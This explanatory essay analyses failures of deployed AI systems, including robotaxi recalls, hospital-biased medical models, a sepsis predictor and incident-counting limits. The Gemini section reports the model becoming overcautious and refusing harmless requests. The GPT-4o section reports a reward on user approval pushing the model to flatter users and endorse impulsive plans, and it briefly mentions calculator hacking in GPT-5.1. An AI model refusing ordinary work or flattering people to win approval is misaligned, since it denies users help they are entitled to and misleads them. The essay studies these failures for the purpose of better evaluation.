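Test-driving would probably not have revealed that Cruise's driverless cars could move after a collision when they should have stayed still. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered about 5 million. On those figures, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%. Cruise changed the software of 950 cars so that they would stay still after this kind of collision. California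 had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The same truck twice

Companies that recall vehicles in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Waymo's reports describe several failures in some detail, but in the four that follow, the company entered nothing in the field for the cause and did not describe its training data or tests.

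Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix in December 2023. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car predicted its motion wrongly and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, but nobody was hurt in either collision.

Pickups, tow trucks and turn lanes are all familiar, so the prediction probably failed because of their combination, as with Koopman's worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare and updated the software in all 444 cars. The second crash illustrates that failures across a fleet are not independent. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers would have judged the pickup separately.

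### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces incidents of this sort to an interaction between software that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and software that predicts what other road users intend. Waymo had changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August. After the change, a car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes drive on because the software treated it as being in the bus's way.

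The car could detect a stopped bus and wait for it. It failed because a mistaken prediction led it to rank one reasonable aim above another. Waymo did not disclose whether that ranking came from training or from a rule that engineers wrote, so it's unclear whether this was goal misgeneralisation.

The case is clearer evidence about testing. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the faulty release, so none of those miles tested the new predictions. According to Waymo, the part that avoids obstructing buses was already in the system and caused this behaviour only after another part changed.

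Waymo changed its software so that its cars would no longer put getting past a school bus ahead of waiting for it. All 3,067 cars had the new software by 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, but schools in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had announced its updates.

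On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus, apparently for a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Shah and colleagues recommend that a system defer to a person when it is uncertain, and the car did so here but received a wrong answer.

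*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the regulator was looking into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's online incident registry entry *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, and about 50 weeks, perhaps 38 of them in term time, passed between the repair and the inquiry. If the repair had cut incidents from four a week to one a week in term time, there would have been 36 before it and 38 after it. The later incidents show that the repair was incomplete, and the remote worker's mistake suggests that they don't all share a cause.

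### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was in the car's response, not its perception. The fault arose on faster roads, where stopping is dangerous, so the software may have given that danger too much weight, but this is a guess.

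Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This makes encounters with floodwater rarer without changing how the cars respond to it. Waymo put the restriction in place within hours, and it works as long as the company can predict where the water will be. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

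Freeway construction has been harder to deal with. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing a lane. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a capability failure, while misplaced priorities would resemble the school bus case, in that the car handled one danger competently but gave too little weight to another.

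In June, Waymo installed software meant to improve recognition and priorities, and its cars returned to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Around the same time, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere.

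Waymo filed a second recall in November because its cars did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already fixed that fault, but at the end of the month it still had no software fix for closed lanes.

The autumn failures may differ from those of April and May in ways that affect the software, much as KataGo learned to beat one ring attack but lost to slightly different ones. Or the June repair may have been too weak. The public documents do not give enough detail to tell which. Waymo could find out by running the June software on recordings of the April and May incidents, then changing the signs, cones and traffic a little at a time.

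### A model that recognised hospitals

Failures are easier to diagnose in medical models, because researchers can run the same model on images from another hospital. Zech and colleagues did this in 2018 with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Their pneumonia model was a research model, not a product in clinical use. After training on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

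Networks trained to identify which hospital an image came from were right more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the hospital was very useful for predicting pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. There were 42,396 images from Mount Sinai and 112,120 from NIH, so about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it.

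The area under the curve is the chance that a random pneumonia image gets a higher score than a random image without pneumonia, with ties counting as half. A rule that gave every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, without looking for pneumonia at all, would therefore get

½ + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which is higher than the trained model's score in Indiana.

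This is a structural failure, as defined earlier. Using the hospital as a cue raised the score on the training distribution, so a held-out test from the same hospitals would have favoured a model that used it. The model's score of 0.931 shows that it also used other information, but the experiment doesn't establish how much it relied on the hospital. In three of the researchers' wider set of five comparisons between familiar and outside hospitals, accuracy was significantly lower at the outside hospitals.

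In 2022, Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed published tests of 86 algorithms for reading medical images, all on data from outside the institutions that had supplied the training data. Performance fell for 81% of the algorithms. This figure exaggerates the problem, because chance alone would produce a small fall about half the time. Larger falls are more informative. Performance fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 49% of the algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 24%. Because these tests used ordinary patients rather than deliberately misleading cases like those in ClinEdge, they are closer to what a new hospital would experience.

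Epic, which sells electronic health records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but in a 2021 study Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

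Part of the gap may come from Epic and the Michigan researchers defining sepsis differently. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. Local training should help with stable differences between hospitals, but it helps much less with kinds of patients that are rare in every hospital, because one hospital's records contain even fewer of them than a pooled collection does.

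### Approval as a test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of what its checks had missed.

The new model had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that its manner was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for excessive agreement, so it had only these impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the model. As with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the company had to notice the behaviour before it could measure it.

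OpenAI thought the cause was a combination of changes that had each seemed helpful. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting flattery. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model that agrees more will earn more of the added reward. The failure is therefore structural, like the pneumonia model's use of the hospital. The trial with users could not reveal the failure because it also measured approval.

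The flattery appeared in everyday conversations, not just on rare inputs, and people noticed it within days. A similar change that affected one conversation in 100,000 could have passed the same checks and stayed in use for much longer. OpenAI said it would add tests for excessive agreement, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good.

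### A range of people

Image generators often draw a group of executives as white men, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. According to Actuaries Digital's *The Unfortunate Preponderance of Edge Cases*, the tuning worked as intended in many cases but went wrong with historical subjects. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War or the American Founding Fathers got pictures that were historically false and, to some, offensive.

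Google said its tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people. It also said the model had become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests. Google turned off the generation of images of people and gradually restored it from August 2024 with a newer image model.

The rules "show a range of people" and "show a range of people where the request leaves it open" give the same result for an office meeting but different results for the Founding Fathers. If Gemini learned the first rule from examples like the office meeting, its failure was goal misgeneralisation, since it could presumably have drawn the Founding Fathers accurately. But Google didn't specify what its tuning consisted of. If the tuning included a standing instruction to vary the people shown, the model may have followed it correctly, and the fault would lie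 in the instruction.

Testers could have found the problem with a few dozen historical requests. These requests were technically simple, and users thought of them almost at once. But someone checking only whether the tuning worked as intended would naturally choose requests like the one for executives, where more variety is an improvement.

### Counting incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts 50 failures of deployed systems by cause and attributes 10% to evaluation, meaning that the tests or monitoring that should have caught the fault were broken, missing or unlike real use. Fourteen of the 50 cases are composites built from anonymised company experience. All five evaluation failures are among the 36 real cases, where they make up 14%. In one of the five, a Waymo car made an error in unusual lighting, which the test set had not covered.

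Bajaj believes that the 10% is a substantial undercount. A bad test seldom leads to a complaint or lawsuit by itself, but it lets through another failure, which people report instead. Labelling each incident with a single cause probably lowers the share further. The GPT-4o update, for example, had both a flawed reward and no test for its main fault, and a single label has to leave one of these out. Bajaj also labelled two cases of invented legal advice or citations by their legal consequences, although the failures arose in the model.

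A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents without seeing Bajaj's answers and agreed on every one. The categories therefore seem clear enough to apply, but both engineers worked from the same short descriptions and could have agreed on the wrong cause.

The collection also applies the term "AI failure" loosely. It draws on the public inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which was conventional software and contributed to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Bajaj also discusses an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a grieving passenger he could claim a discount after travelling. The chatbot may not have been a language model. The passenger used it in November 2022, and the tribunal that ruled for him noted that the airline had provided no information about how it worked.

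### Why incident records give no rates

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of times the system could have failed, but incident records rarely include either.

The first count is incomplete because somebody has to notice a failure and report it. The Austin bus had cameras that film passing vehicles, but a car that passes a bus without them may leave no record outside the company. NHTSA began its investigation after a single incident in the news, and judged from the miles Waymo had driven that earlier incidents were likely. In Bajaj's collection, 19 of the 36 real incidents set off no alert, and people discovered them through audits, reviews or complaints. The typical delay before discovery was two hours for breakdowns such as outages, and 30 days for the five evaluation failures.

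Records of failures in deployed systems over-represent visible harm. A collision leaves damage and witnesses, but if a model calls an X-ray normal when the patient has a collapsed lung, the result may look like any other missed diagnosis, and nobody may ever connect it with the software.

Records of failures often omit how many times the system met the situation in which it could fail. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the school bus fault. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week during the nine weeks that the faulty release was in wide use, which makes one citation per 1.5 million miles. But a car can fail in this way only when it meets a stopped school bus, and Waymo's recall report does not give the number of those encounters. If there were 1,000, the fleet failed at least 1.2% of the time, and if there were 100,000, the known failures amount to 0.012%.

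Companies also have reasons to leave things out. Cruise's first reports to the authorities omitted that its car had dragged the woman, and the company later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. Second-hand records also contain errors. Rivers gives the size of Waymo's November recalls as 4,488 vehicles, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats 3,871, the figure from the summer recall.

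Even a well-documented incident may not be a failure of the system. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo reported minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit the child too. To judge the software, investigators would need to determine when the child first became visible and how fast a cautious driver would have been going with a crossing guard and other children nearby.

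### Fewer crashes and recurring faults

Despite these cases, the evidence on crashes suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. According to Rivers, the company puts its rate of serious crashes at 95% below that of human drivers. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes its claim of "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians". Both figures come from the company, but the independent study described earlier also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds.

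Automated cars can have a low overall crash rate and still have a persistent rare fault. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 serious crashes and automated cars would have five, one of them caused by a fault that no human driver has. If that fault caused three crashes instead of one, the cars would have seven crashes, still 93% fewer than human drivers. Someone who watched only the total might not notice the change.

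Some faults don't affect crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents of the autumn. The cars may have been lucky, or they may have still been able to detect and avoid people after misjudging the situation, as Waymo argued in the school bus case. Eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision are not much reassurance, because by the exact form of the rule of three they are compatible with a collision in up to 24% of such incidents.

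Regulators therefore have to decide how much weight to give a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. California acted on the closed lanes before any crash because construction workers were in them.
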